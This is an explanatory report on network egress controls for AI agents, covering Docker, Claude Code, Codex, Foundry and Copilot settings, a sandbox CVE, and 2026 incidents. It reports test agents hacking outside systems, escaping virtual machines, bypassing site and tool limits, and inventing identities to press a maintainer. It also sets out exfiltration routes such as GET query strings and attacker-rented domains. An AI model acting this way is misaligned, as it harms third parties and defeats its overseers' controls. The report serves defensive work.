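Docker Sandboxes isolate agents on the developer's machine more strongly than Claude Code does, but they have much the same network problem. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine that it fully controls, and a proxy on the host machine filters its outbound connections. In early 2026, Docker warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could open a channel for exfiltration, and that domain fronting might get past the filter.

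Docker was too pessimistic in describing domain fronting as inherent to HTTPS proxying. Its own proxy decrypts most traffic by default to enforce rules and insert credentials. Docker lists the inability to detect domain fronting as a drawback for connections that the user exempts from decryption, which implies that decryption can help. But Docker also stated that its filter didn't inspect traffic content, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can detect domain fronting only if it is programmed to check for it.

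Docker's sandbox defaults have become stricter. In early 2026, Docker let a new sandbox reach the whole public internet and blocked only private and local addresses. It now describes the policy as deny-by-default. Users choose among three presets, which Docker's *Local policy* calls Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced permits common development services, including wildcards for Google's APIs and Microsoft's cloud storage. Outsiders can rent storage under both wildcards, so the capability question applies to them as much as to github.com.

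Docker's earlier documentation reversed the usual meanings of "allowlist" and "denylist". It used "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for one that blocks everything except listed destinations. Because mode names can mislead, it is safer to compare products by how they treat an unlisted host.

Docker differs from Claude Code in two other ways. When an organisation enforces a policy in Docker, it replaces the developer's rules, whereas Claude Code merges lists unless the administrator locks them. Docker's virtual machine also encloses the whole agent, not just its shell commands. But local tool servers are outside the boundary in both products, and Docker advises users to treat them as trusted parts of the host machine.

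### CVE-2025-66479: an empty list that blocked nothing

In November 2025, Anthropic's sandbox runtime was found to impose no network restrictions when a developer left the list of allowed domains empty, expecting to block all network access. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reports that this let sandboxed code make network requests outside the sandbox.

The error occurred because the software used one test, whether the list contained any domains, to decide both whether to run the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network. When the list was empty, a proxy would have had nothing to permit, so the software didn't start one, but it also dropped the network restriction. A list with even one domain worked as intended. The fix separated the two decisions.

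The flaw affected every version of the runtime before 0.0.16 and Claude Code, which uses the runtime for its sandbox. A GitHub user reported it on 18 November, and a security researcher independently reported it three days later with a demonstration in Claude Code. Anthropic released the fixed runtime on 24 November and included the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 two days later. In the researcher's tests, a connection that succeeded in version 2.0.54 failed in 2.0.55.

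Anthropic fixed the vulnerability quickly but disclosed it poorly. It published the vulnerability in early December under the name of the runtime, a component that many Claude Code users had probably never heard of. Claude Code got no separate CVE number, and its release notes mentioned only a fix to the proxy's DNS handling. Users who had relied on an empty list had little reason to suspect that secrets might have leaked, or to replace them.

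INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10, and classifies it as "Protection Mechanism Failure", which fits well. The score seems too low for someone who had chosen an empty list of allowed domains because the machine held sensitive data, although people with at least one allowed domain were unaffected. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports another flaw in the network sandbox, which was fixed in March 2026 without a CVE number or a mention in the release notes.

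Two administrators with identical empty allowlists could have opposite policies, even without a bug. Under Docker's organisation policies, an empty allowlist makes the sandbox use the account's default. Docker now sets that default to deny everything, but accounts created before the change keep a default that allows everything not explicitly blocked.

The configuration was correct, so finding Anthropic's bug required attempting a connection that the sandbox should refuse. Docker has a command that reports whether its current policy would permit a given host. This helps find mistakes in the rules, but it can't show that the sandbox enforces them. A test of enforcement has to run inside the sandbox and use the real network.

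A test of the filter also has to run the way the agent's own commands run. In Claude Code, a command the developer types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands and to decline any offer to retry a failed one without the sandbox. A sensible set of tests would try to reach an unlisted host, make a direct connection that avoids the proxy, and reach an allowed host. The connection to the allowed host has to succeed, because otherwise a broken network connection could look like a working filter. An organisation should repeat the tests after each update with the exact settings it uses, including an empty list if it relies on one.

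## How OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub limit cloud-hosted agents

A cloud-hosted agent works in a container or virtual machine that the vendor runs, so an attacker usually finds less to steal there than on a developer's laptop. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) says the Codex desktop app can read any file on the user's computer, while the cloud version can read only the code files it receives at the start. But the customer usually can't filter a cloud agent's traffic with its own firewall, and depends on the settings the vendor offers and on whoever is allowed to change them.

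### Codex cloud goes offline after setup

When a user submits a task to Codex cloud, OpenAI prepares a container with the chosen code branch and the user's setup scripts, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. The scripts have full internet access so they can install the project's dependencies. The agent starts after they finish and has no internet access by default. The environment's secrets are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. With these defaults, an agent that reads a file containing malicious instructions has no connection to an attacker's server, and it has no secrets to send unless someone left one in the code.

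This is close to the UK NCSC's advice for high-risk work, and it works well for fixing a bug in a project with a fixed set of dependencies. If the agent needs another library partway through, the user has to add it to the setup script or give the agent internet access.

The setup phase is the weak point because a malicious package can run code during installation, when it would have an open network connection and access to the project's secrets. Such an attack doesn't need to fool the agent.

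A misled agent might also be able to exploit the setup phase indirectly. Setup scripts often install the packages listed in a repository file. If injected text leads the agent to add a malicious package to that file, the package can't connect to the internet during the current task, but a later task that starts from the changed branch could install it with full internet access. Someone therefore has to check changes to dependency files before starting a new task from that branch. OpenAI does tell users to review the agent's output and work log.

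### The three domain settings

A user who turns on the agent's internet access chooses one of three domain settings for that environment. PromptArmor, which advises companies on configuring AI tools, has rated the risk of each.

| Setting | What the agent can reach | PromptArmor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the domains the user adds | Medium |
| Common dependencies | 71 preset domains, plus any the user adds | High |
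| All (unrestricted) | Every domain | Critical |

"None" means that the user starts with an empty list, but a hurried reader could take it to mean no restrictions.

The preset covers far more than most projects need. A Python project may need only pypi.org and pythonhosted.org to install its packages, but the preset also allows access to the registries for Haskell, Perl and Ruby, among others. It allows gitlab.com, bitbucket.org and sourceforge.net, where anyone can open an account and publish. It also allows the very broad domains google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com.

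Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can run their own servers under azure.com addresses. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that took data out of Codex through this domain, and PromptArmor reported in May 2026 that the attack still worked.

PromptArmor also objects that attackers know many users rely on the preset. An attacker who finds one way to send data out through a listed domain can try it against all of those users without knowing their individual settings, as with any popular preset.

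OpenAI advises users to allow only the domains and methods they need, but says finding the right domains may take some trial and error. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, a later Chinese version of the same documentation, has the same defaults and 71 domains. It adds that users can start with a preset known to work and then narrow it. PromptArmor recommends leaving access off. If a task requires access, it recommends starting from the empty list and adding only vetted domains.

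PromptArmor's approach is safer, because a user who gets a task working with the preset has little reason to narrow it later. OpenAI explains how to add domains to the preset but not how to remove them, so narrowing it probably means switching to "None" and entering the necessary domains by hand. A reasonable compromise is to try the preset on code that isn't sensitive, note which domains the task contacts, and allow only those in the real environment.

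PromptArmor also recommends a new environment for each use. Codex can take tasks from Slack, GitHub and the project-tracking service Linear, where outsiders may be able to write text that the agent reads. PromptArmor warns that such text could steer the model towards an environment that holds sensitive data or has weak outbound limits. If one environment serves every project, its allowlist has to include every domain any project needs.

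### What a limit on HTTP methods stops

Users can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which Willison considered wise because the preset contains so many domains. This blocks POST and PUT, which normally carry uploaded files in the request body, so the agent can't publish a package, open an issue or upload a file in the usual way, even on a permitted site. The filter has to decrypt traffic to enforce this rule.

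Data can still leave in the address of a GET request. An address may end with a query, the text after a question mark that normally holds something like a search term. Injected instructions could make the agent fetch a page with an access key in the query. The server would return an ordinary page and record the key in its request log.

The limit does slow large thefts. The HTTP standard recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 characters, so a 40-character access key fits in a single request. A megabyte of source code becomes about 1.33 million characters in base64, a common way to write arbitrary data as text, and would need roughly 170 requests. A script could send them quickly, but 170 requests in a row with very long addresses would be easier to notice than one upload.

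The attacker gets the data only if they can read the server's log. If the agent fetches a page from github.com, the address goes to GitHub, and outsiders normally never see it. If it fetches a page from a server that the attacker rents under azure.com, the attacker sees the whole address. The method limit therefore adds strong protection to a short allowlist of sites whose logs outsiders can't read. It adds less to the preset, and under the "All" setting it hardly prevents theft, because the attacker can use any server.

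The limit can also interfere with harmless work, such as downloading code with Git over HTTPS, which normally uses POST. It restricts only what the agent sends, so a GET request can still bring in a malicious package or a page with injected instructions.

### Microsoft Foundry's invoice agent

Microsoft Foundry runs agents that companies write themselves, which Microsoft calls hosted agents. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) explains Foundry's outbound limits using the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent needs to reach two hosts, one to look up vendors and one to check payment records. But a document might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library might connect to an address the developer didn't expect.

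The developer restricts the agent as follows:

1. Write a policy with two rules, one allowing the finance host and one allowing the vendor host. Imam recommends exact hostnames, which a reviewer can understand more easily than a broad wildcard.
2. Set the default action to Deny, so that the policy covers every other destination.
3. Attach the policy to the agent in Audit mode and observe its calls in a test environment.
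4. Switch to Enforced mode, then test a call that should succeed and one that should fail.

Audit mode only monitors traffic and doesn't block it, even when the default action is Deny. With that default, if the agent tries to send an invoice to the unfamiliar link, the upload succeeds in Audit mode and fails in Enforced mode. A reviewer could reasonably conclude from the sample policy that the agent was already confined, because it contains both "Deny" and "Blocking", a setting that belongs to the wider policy around the network rules.

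Used properly, Audit mode removes much of the guesswork from writing an allowlist. The developer still has to decide whether each observed destination belongs on it, since a malicious library's connections would appear among the legitimate ones. A short test may also miss a host that the agent needs only at the end of the month, and Enforced mode would then block that call. Test data is safer than real data in Audit mode because the mode doesn't block malicious connections.

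Imam warns that a list of tools is not a network boundary. If a developer writes a destination check into an agent's vendor-lookup tool, the check covers only requests made through that tool. A library elsewhere in the program can open its own connection and avoid the check. Foundry attaches the network policy to the agent's definition, outside the application code, so the policy can also cover the library's request.

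Microsoft describes two routes for outbound traffic from a hosted agent in a customer's virtual network. The agent's own traffic leaves directly from its small virtual machine, while calls to tool servers go through a proxy. A company that filtered only at the proxy would miss traffic that the agent's code sends directly. Because the direct route runs through the customer's subnet, the customer may be able to add a firewall there, which is rarely possible with a hosted agent.

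Foundry keeps open the connections that the platform itself requires, even in Enforced mode. Imam says that a Deny default doesn't block every connection from the agent's environment. A company using Foundry should review those connections as carefully as its own allowlist.

In September, Microsoft described its outbound controls for hosted agents as a preview for development and evaluation, offered no service guarantee, and warned against using them in production. That warning is now out of date. On 24 November, Brady (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that the controls were generally available.

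A developer apparently still has to choose to use the network rules, which are part of a guardrail policy, the same kind of policy that screens an agent's prompts and answers for harmful content. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, which covers the content rules, a hosted agent runs without a guardrail if its definition doesn't include one. So an agent with no policy attached probably has no outbound limit either. If the definition includes a guardrail but doesn't name a policy, Foundry applies Microsoft's default one, which may not contain the necessary network rules.

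Azure's sandboxes, a separate Microsoft product, support more detailed rules. According to Microsoft's *Control egress*, a rule can match a path and an HTTP method as well as a host, so a company could let an agent read one part of a site but block any upload to it. These rules require full traffic inspection. If the user sets inspection to "None", traffic bypasses the policy, so a Deny default has no effect. Microsoft's example allows every host under github.com, which is much broader than the exact hostnames Imam recommends.

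### GitHub Copilot's firewall

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, and delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that other people can review. GitHub limits the agent's internet access with a firewall that is on by default, together with a recommended allowlist. The list covers:

- package repositories for common operating systems, such as Debian and Ubuntu
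- container registries, including Docker Hub and those of Azure and Amazon
- package registries for popular programming languages
- certificate authorities, which programs contact to check encryption certificates
- hosts that supply web browsers for Playwright, a browser-automation tool.

Copilot can therefore download dependencies while it works, which Codex's agent can't do by default. In the poisoned-issue example, Copilot could read the issue and might run the script. The upload to httpbin.org should fail, because a site for testing web requests fits none of these categories. But the recommended list shares the main weakness of OpenAI's preset, since outsiders can publish to many package and container registries.

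When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This is more useful than a silent failure because reviewers can see that something in the repository may be trying to send data out. Like approval prompts, these warnings work only if they are rare.

The firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, inside the GitHub Actions environment. Like Claude Code's shell sandbox, it doesn't cover MCP servers. It also doesn't cover the setup steps a repository configures for Copilot. GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and says customers shouldn't consider it a comprehensive security solution.

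The firewall also always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub. The agent needs them to deliver its work, but injected text might cause it to include a secret in the pull request, which anyone could read if the repository is public.

Customers can add domains or URLs to the allowlist. An entry for the domain packages.contoso.corp also permits all its subdomains. A URL entry for the folder project-1 on that host permits only that folder and its contents, over the protocol given in the URL. On a shared site where each customer has a separate path, a company can therefore allow its own path without allowing other customers' paths.

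### Who may change Copilot's rules

In July 2025, GitHub let repositories change the firewall by adding hosts, dropping the recommended list, or turning the firewall off (*Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). In April 2026, it announced central controls that let an organisation force the firewall and the recommended list on or off across all its repositories, and prevent repositories from adding their own entries (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

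By default, however, the firewall is still configured per repository, so any repository administrator can switch it off. To prevent this, an organisation has to enable the firewall for all repositories and disable custom rules. It must configure Copilot code review separately, because that feature has its own firewall settings.

Central control also has a drawback, because entries on the organisation's own allowlist apply to every repository and a repository can't delete them. If the organisation bans custom rules and one team needs an outside service, the organisation has to open that service to all its repositories. A large company with varied projects may be safer letting repositories add narrow entries and reviewing those entries regularly.

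### The three products compared

| | Codex cloud | Foundry hosted agents | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Agent offline | Apparently no limit until someone attaches a policy | Firewall with a recommended allowlist |
| Granularity | Domains, plus a limit on methods | Exact hostnames in Microsoft's example | Domains or web addresses with paths |
| Who may change the rule | Users, for each environment | People who can write the account's policies or deploy the agent | Repository administrators, unless the organisation locks the settings |
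| What stays open | Setup scripts | Connections the platform requires | MCP servers, setup steps and GitHub's own hosts |

Codex has the strictest default, and Foundry has the loosest. The difference matters less after careful configuration, because an administrator could apply the invoice agent's two-host rule in all three. In Codex, the administrator would choose "None" and add the two hosts. In Copilot, they would turn off the recommended list before adding them. Copilot would then also permit subdomains of the two hosts, unless the administrator entered full web addresses.

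Defaults still matter because many people never change them. A developer who knows nothing about outbound traffic gets an offline agent from OpenAI and a filtered one from GitHub. In Foundry, the same developer has to know that the network policy exists, attach it, and switch it from Audit to Enforced. Microsoft may expect more expertise from its customers, since they write and deploy their own agents.

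None of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub relies on a person to approve connections while the agent works. This suits agents that run unattended, and it avoids the approval fatigue that weakens default-ask. However, a task may fail because a host is missing from the allowlist, and the user finds out only afterwards.

A company that wants one policy for all its staff has the most direct control with Copilot. In Codex, a workspace setting determines whether users may enable internet access, but PromptArmor says users are responsible for configuring the network access of their own environments. In Foundry, one person can write the policy for the account and another can deploy an agent without it. Microsoft documents a query that returns the name of the policy attached to an agent, so the company can check each deployed version. It also has to open the policy to check that the network rules are in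 Enforced mode.

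## What AI laboratories changed after their agents reached real websites in 2026

AI laboratories run agents under riskier conditions than most customers do, because the models may not have finished their safety training and the laboratories often switch off some safeguards to test hacking ability. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents they were testing had taken unauthorised actions on other people's systems. Each then tightened its rules on internet access.

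### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access, but they could install software through a package service it hosted, which could fetch packages from the internet. The isolation failed at this service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck on their tasks then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

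The agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

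An agent had first reached the internet on 26 May, during an earlier training run. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came 54 days later, on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the activity. One of its teams saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

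Part of the problem was therefore escalation, and OpenAI also changed its escalation rule. After an alert of the highest severity, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles default-deny because the activity stops when responders are unsure whether the alarm is real.

OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not run it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the same incident.

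OpenAI said in August that it had built network controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. The action plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also includes regular automated security testing.

### OpenAI takes frontier training offline

A second failure came two months after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model in training got online on 20 September because of a badly configured server. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October. Those dates imply that OpenAI noticed and responded to the problem within about a day, far faster than in July. Constantin mentions no harm to outsiders.

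On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The models search and browse a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI says it will keep this rule until better safeguards are in place.

OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new arrangement, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found several weaknesses, including some that let them escape their virtual machines. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It says the agents found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting it, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

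"Offline" tests also keep some outside connections. Constantin reports that OpenAI considers full isolation impossible for now because tests still need these connections to run and to be monitored. Microsoft's Foundry has a similar exception for connections its platform requires. These connections need their own restrictions, or agents could get out through them.

The offline rule was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that publication, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

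Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the 54 days that passed before the July investigation, so the automatic stop probably matters more than the speed of the manual one. Neither stop would necessarily remove a program that an agent had already started on someone else's server.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

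### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed two groups of cases that call for different controls. The more serious group consists of four incidents in hacking tests that one outside partner built. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

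Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems in all four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. An internal research model attacked other third-party systems.

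Anthropic was also slow to detect the four incidents. It found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. That result is reassuring about the past, but searching old transcripts can't stop an attack in progress.

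*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has since added, which checks for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a network rule, the classifier has to recognise the behaviour to stop it, so it works better as a second layer than as a replacement for isolation.

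Anthropic considers the misconduct narrower than it might appear. It says that Claude never left its assigned exercise, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide evidence, and that in some cases Claude tried to stop the task. These distinctions matter for judging the models, but less so to the company whose website Claude attacked.

### Forms and restrictions on real websites

The second group appears in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In these cases Claude could reach live websites, and it went beyond what it should have done there. Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories:

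- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account
- getting around limits in Claude's own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the earlier four.

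Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for all its internal evaluations, which Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Constantin's article of 24 October does not mention an end to the suspension, but its status since then is less clear than that of OpenAI's rule. The suspension also does not appear to cover Anthropic's internal use of Claude outside evaluations, which produced some of the October cases.

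### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts a hacking challenge, and it ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

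In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a human maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these incidents, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

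The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Detection took up to three days, much less than at OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have blocked the first action.

AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, as it had already done for its other evaluations. Staff must justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope.

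### Access that was too broad and isolation that failed

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) uses that fact to distinguish two kinds of failure. A containment failure occurs when an agent defeats the security controls, as happened at OpenAI. An authority failure occurs when an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task, as happened at AISI.

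Anthropic's misconfigured tests do not fit either description well, because nobody had meant to grant internet access, but Claude didn't have to break out to get it. For choosing outbound controls, a more useful question is whether the operator meant to allow the connection. If so, the permission was too broad. If not, the isolation failed, whether an agent broke it or a person set it up wrongly.

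| Case | Access the operator intended | Outbound control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Open internet | Tools downloaded in advance, or a short allowlist |
| Anthropic's October cases | Live websites | Read-only requests, with approval before submitting a form |
| Anthropic's partner-built tests | None | A connection test before each run |
| OpenAI, July | Packages only, through an internal service | A separate default-deny filter around that service |
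| OpenAI, September | Apparently none | Configuration checks and an automatic stop |

A narrower allowlist doesn't help once isolation has failed, because traffic no longer passes through the filter that applies it. A startup check like the one in Arctic-SWE, which tries addresses that should be blocked, would probably have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests, and it needs few enough resources to run every time. The check would probably have missed OpenAI's July problem, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

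Protection against unknown flaws requires a second barrier that does not depend on the first. OpenAI's package service had internet access for a limited purpose, but nothing effectively restricted it to that purpose once agents had compromised it. A filter outside the service that allowed only the registries it needed would have blocked connections to unrelated sites. NVIDIA's red team recommends this kind of control, saying that default-deny should apply at every boundary an agent touches. Loading the packages beforehand is safer still, because the service then needs no internet access while the agents work.

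Loading tools in advance would also have met AISI's need for them. If a test requires a live site such as GitHub, a hostname rule is too coarse, and the proxy would have to let the agent download but not post. That would block most form and code submissions, but not data hidden in a web address.

Sometimes an agent has to change something on a site to do its job, and no outbound rule can separate the right change from the wrong one. ASD (2026), in its notice of 11 August, described an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. An allowlist would have had to include the booking site, so it would not have blocked either change.

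For individuals, ASD repeats the May guidance's advice on low-risk tasks and human approval, and stresses approval when other services or users are involved. It does not mention outbound network controls, which is reasonable in this case because the gym could have prevented the damage by enforcing its booking rules on its own server. ASD accordingly tells organisations that run online services to check their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly.

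Better test design can also reduce an agent's reasons to leave the test environment. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident, 93% came from that unsolved group. At AISI, an error in some prompts led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI now checks that the intended route works. This won't be enough by itself, since some of its agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed.

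### What the laboratories lose by cutting access

OpenAI says its response to the July incident took substantial engineering effort and brought significant costs and delays to its research. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Training on a stored copy of the web probably also has a continuing drawback. A model can practise searching and reading there, but a stored page cannot respond to a booking or an order as a live site would.

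The loss may be greater in evaluations. AISI granted internet access because a human attacker would have it. An offline test could therefore understate what a model can do, and it could also miss misconduct. AISI had not anticipated the deception it found, and Anthropic's October cases arose on real sites. A mock website can record whether an agent submits a form it shouldn't, but the agent may behave differently if it suspects the site is fake. AISI still cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

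Some of this research doesn't need a live connection, so it can examine a model's choices without exposing another company to them. For example, Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its incidents to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Given the edited transcript, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Internet access is also only one part of what makes a test realistic. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. Hacking tests without those safeguards already differ greatly from ordinary use, so keeping them online puts outsiders at risk without making the tests a good guide to how customers' agents behave. Live access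 is easier to defend for tests of ordinary tasks with the normal safeguards on, and AISI's requirement to justify each grant of access allows for that distinction. A blanket suspension like Anthropic's is simpler to enforce, but it stops both kinds of test.

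## How binding the guidance is

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed these restrictions on themselves and can lift them. Most guidance on agents' outbound traffic has no legal force either. The binding rules are mostly older and apply to network traffic in general, so whether they cover an agent depends on the system it runs in and the data it can reach.

### Advice, and what "mandatory" means

The six agencies' joint guidance ends with a disclaimer that the material is "of a general nature and should not be regarded as legal advice" and that the agencies accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), presents the contents as recommendations. The agencies sometimes use firmer wording, as in the conclusion, where they call strong governance, monitoring and human oversight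 "essential prerequisites". However, the document gives them no power to penalise an organisation that lacks these measures.

NVIDIA's red team calls three controls mandatory because, in its technical opinion, an organisation without them remains open to attacks the team has seen in practice. But NVIDIA can't inspect its readers' systems or fine readers who ignore the guidance, and its own NemoClaw departs from the red team's rule on stored approvals.

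The UK NCSC's August advice to deny network access by default is stricter than the joint guidance but no more binding. OWASP's Top 10 and ETSI's standard are voluntary too, although a customer can require either in a contract.

### Defaults and locked settings

A product's default, such as the offline start of Codex's cloud agent, often has more effect than any of these documents because it applies unless the user changes it. An administrator's lock, such as the managed domain list in Claude Code, is stronger because the developer can't change it from inside the product.

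Defaults can also be insecure, as with Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default. Vendors can change defaults in an update, too. Docker's change made its sandboxes stricter, but a later change could loosen restrictions that customers rely on. Setting the restriction explicitly is safer, even where it matches the default.

### How a voluntary control becomes compulsory

A technical document becomes binding when a law or contract refers to it. NIST can't order a software company to adopt SP 800-53, but the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires US federal agencies to follow NIST's security standards. One of those, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their controls from SP 800-53. FISMA also covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf.

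For a federal system of moderate or high impact, deny by default is therefore part of the compulsory starting set of controls. An agency can adapt the set to its circumstances, but it has to document its reasons. A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the system goes into use. If an agent runs without an outbound limit, the records should show who accepted that risk.

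FedRAMP applies the same catalogue to cloud suppliers. A supplier that wants federal agencies to put their data in its service has to show that it meets the controls, normally through tests by an independent assessor. FedRAMP does not bind suppliers with no federal customers.

If a defence contractor's internal systems hold sensitive but unclassified government information, its contract normally requires the controls in another NIST document, SP 800-171. Requirement 3.13.6 in the second revision of that document is to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. This applies to a coding agent on such a system even if the contractor sells no cloud service.

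Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework directs government departments to apply ASD's *Information Security Manual*, so the manual's September controls on approving agents' actions and logging their external requests are binding on those departments. No similar policy directs them to apply the joint guidance, which ASD released four months earlier.

### Payment card data

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) contains the clearest outbound rule that applies to private companies. Businesses accept the standard through their contracts with the banks and processors that handle their card payments. Nevada law also requires businesses that take cards there to follow it.

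Requirement 1.3.2 covers traffic leaving the cardholder data environment. This means the systems that store, process or transmit card data, and any others with unrestricted connections to them. WithPCI's *1.3.2 Outbound traffic from the CDE is restricted* reproduces the wording from version 4.0.1, which has two parts:

- The organisation restricts outbound traffic "to only traffic that is necessary".
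- "All other traffic is specifically denied."

An assessor checks this first in the organisation's written configuration standards and then in the settings of its firewalls and similar devices, so a good policy that nobody has put into effect fails. According to Powerpipe, which makes software for checking cloud accounts against such rules, the aim is to keep intruders and compromised components from communicating with untrusted outside hosts. A misled agent fits that description well, although the standard was written with ordinary malicious software in mind.

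Whether an agent falls under 1.3.2 depends on where it runs:

- If it runs on a server that processes card payments, the rule covers its traffic.
- If it runs on a developer's laptop with unrestricted access to that server, the laptop is part of the environment and the rule applies there too.
- If the laptop can reach the server only through a tightly restricted gateway, it is probably outside the environment. Requirement 1.5.1 still calls for security controls on devices that connect to both the internet and the card environment, and users must not be able to alter those controls without management's authorisation.
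- If a shop sends customers to a payment provider's page and never handles card data itself, its agent normally has no card environment to run in.

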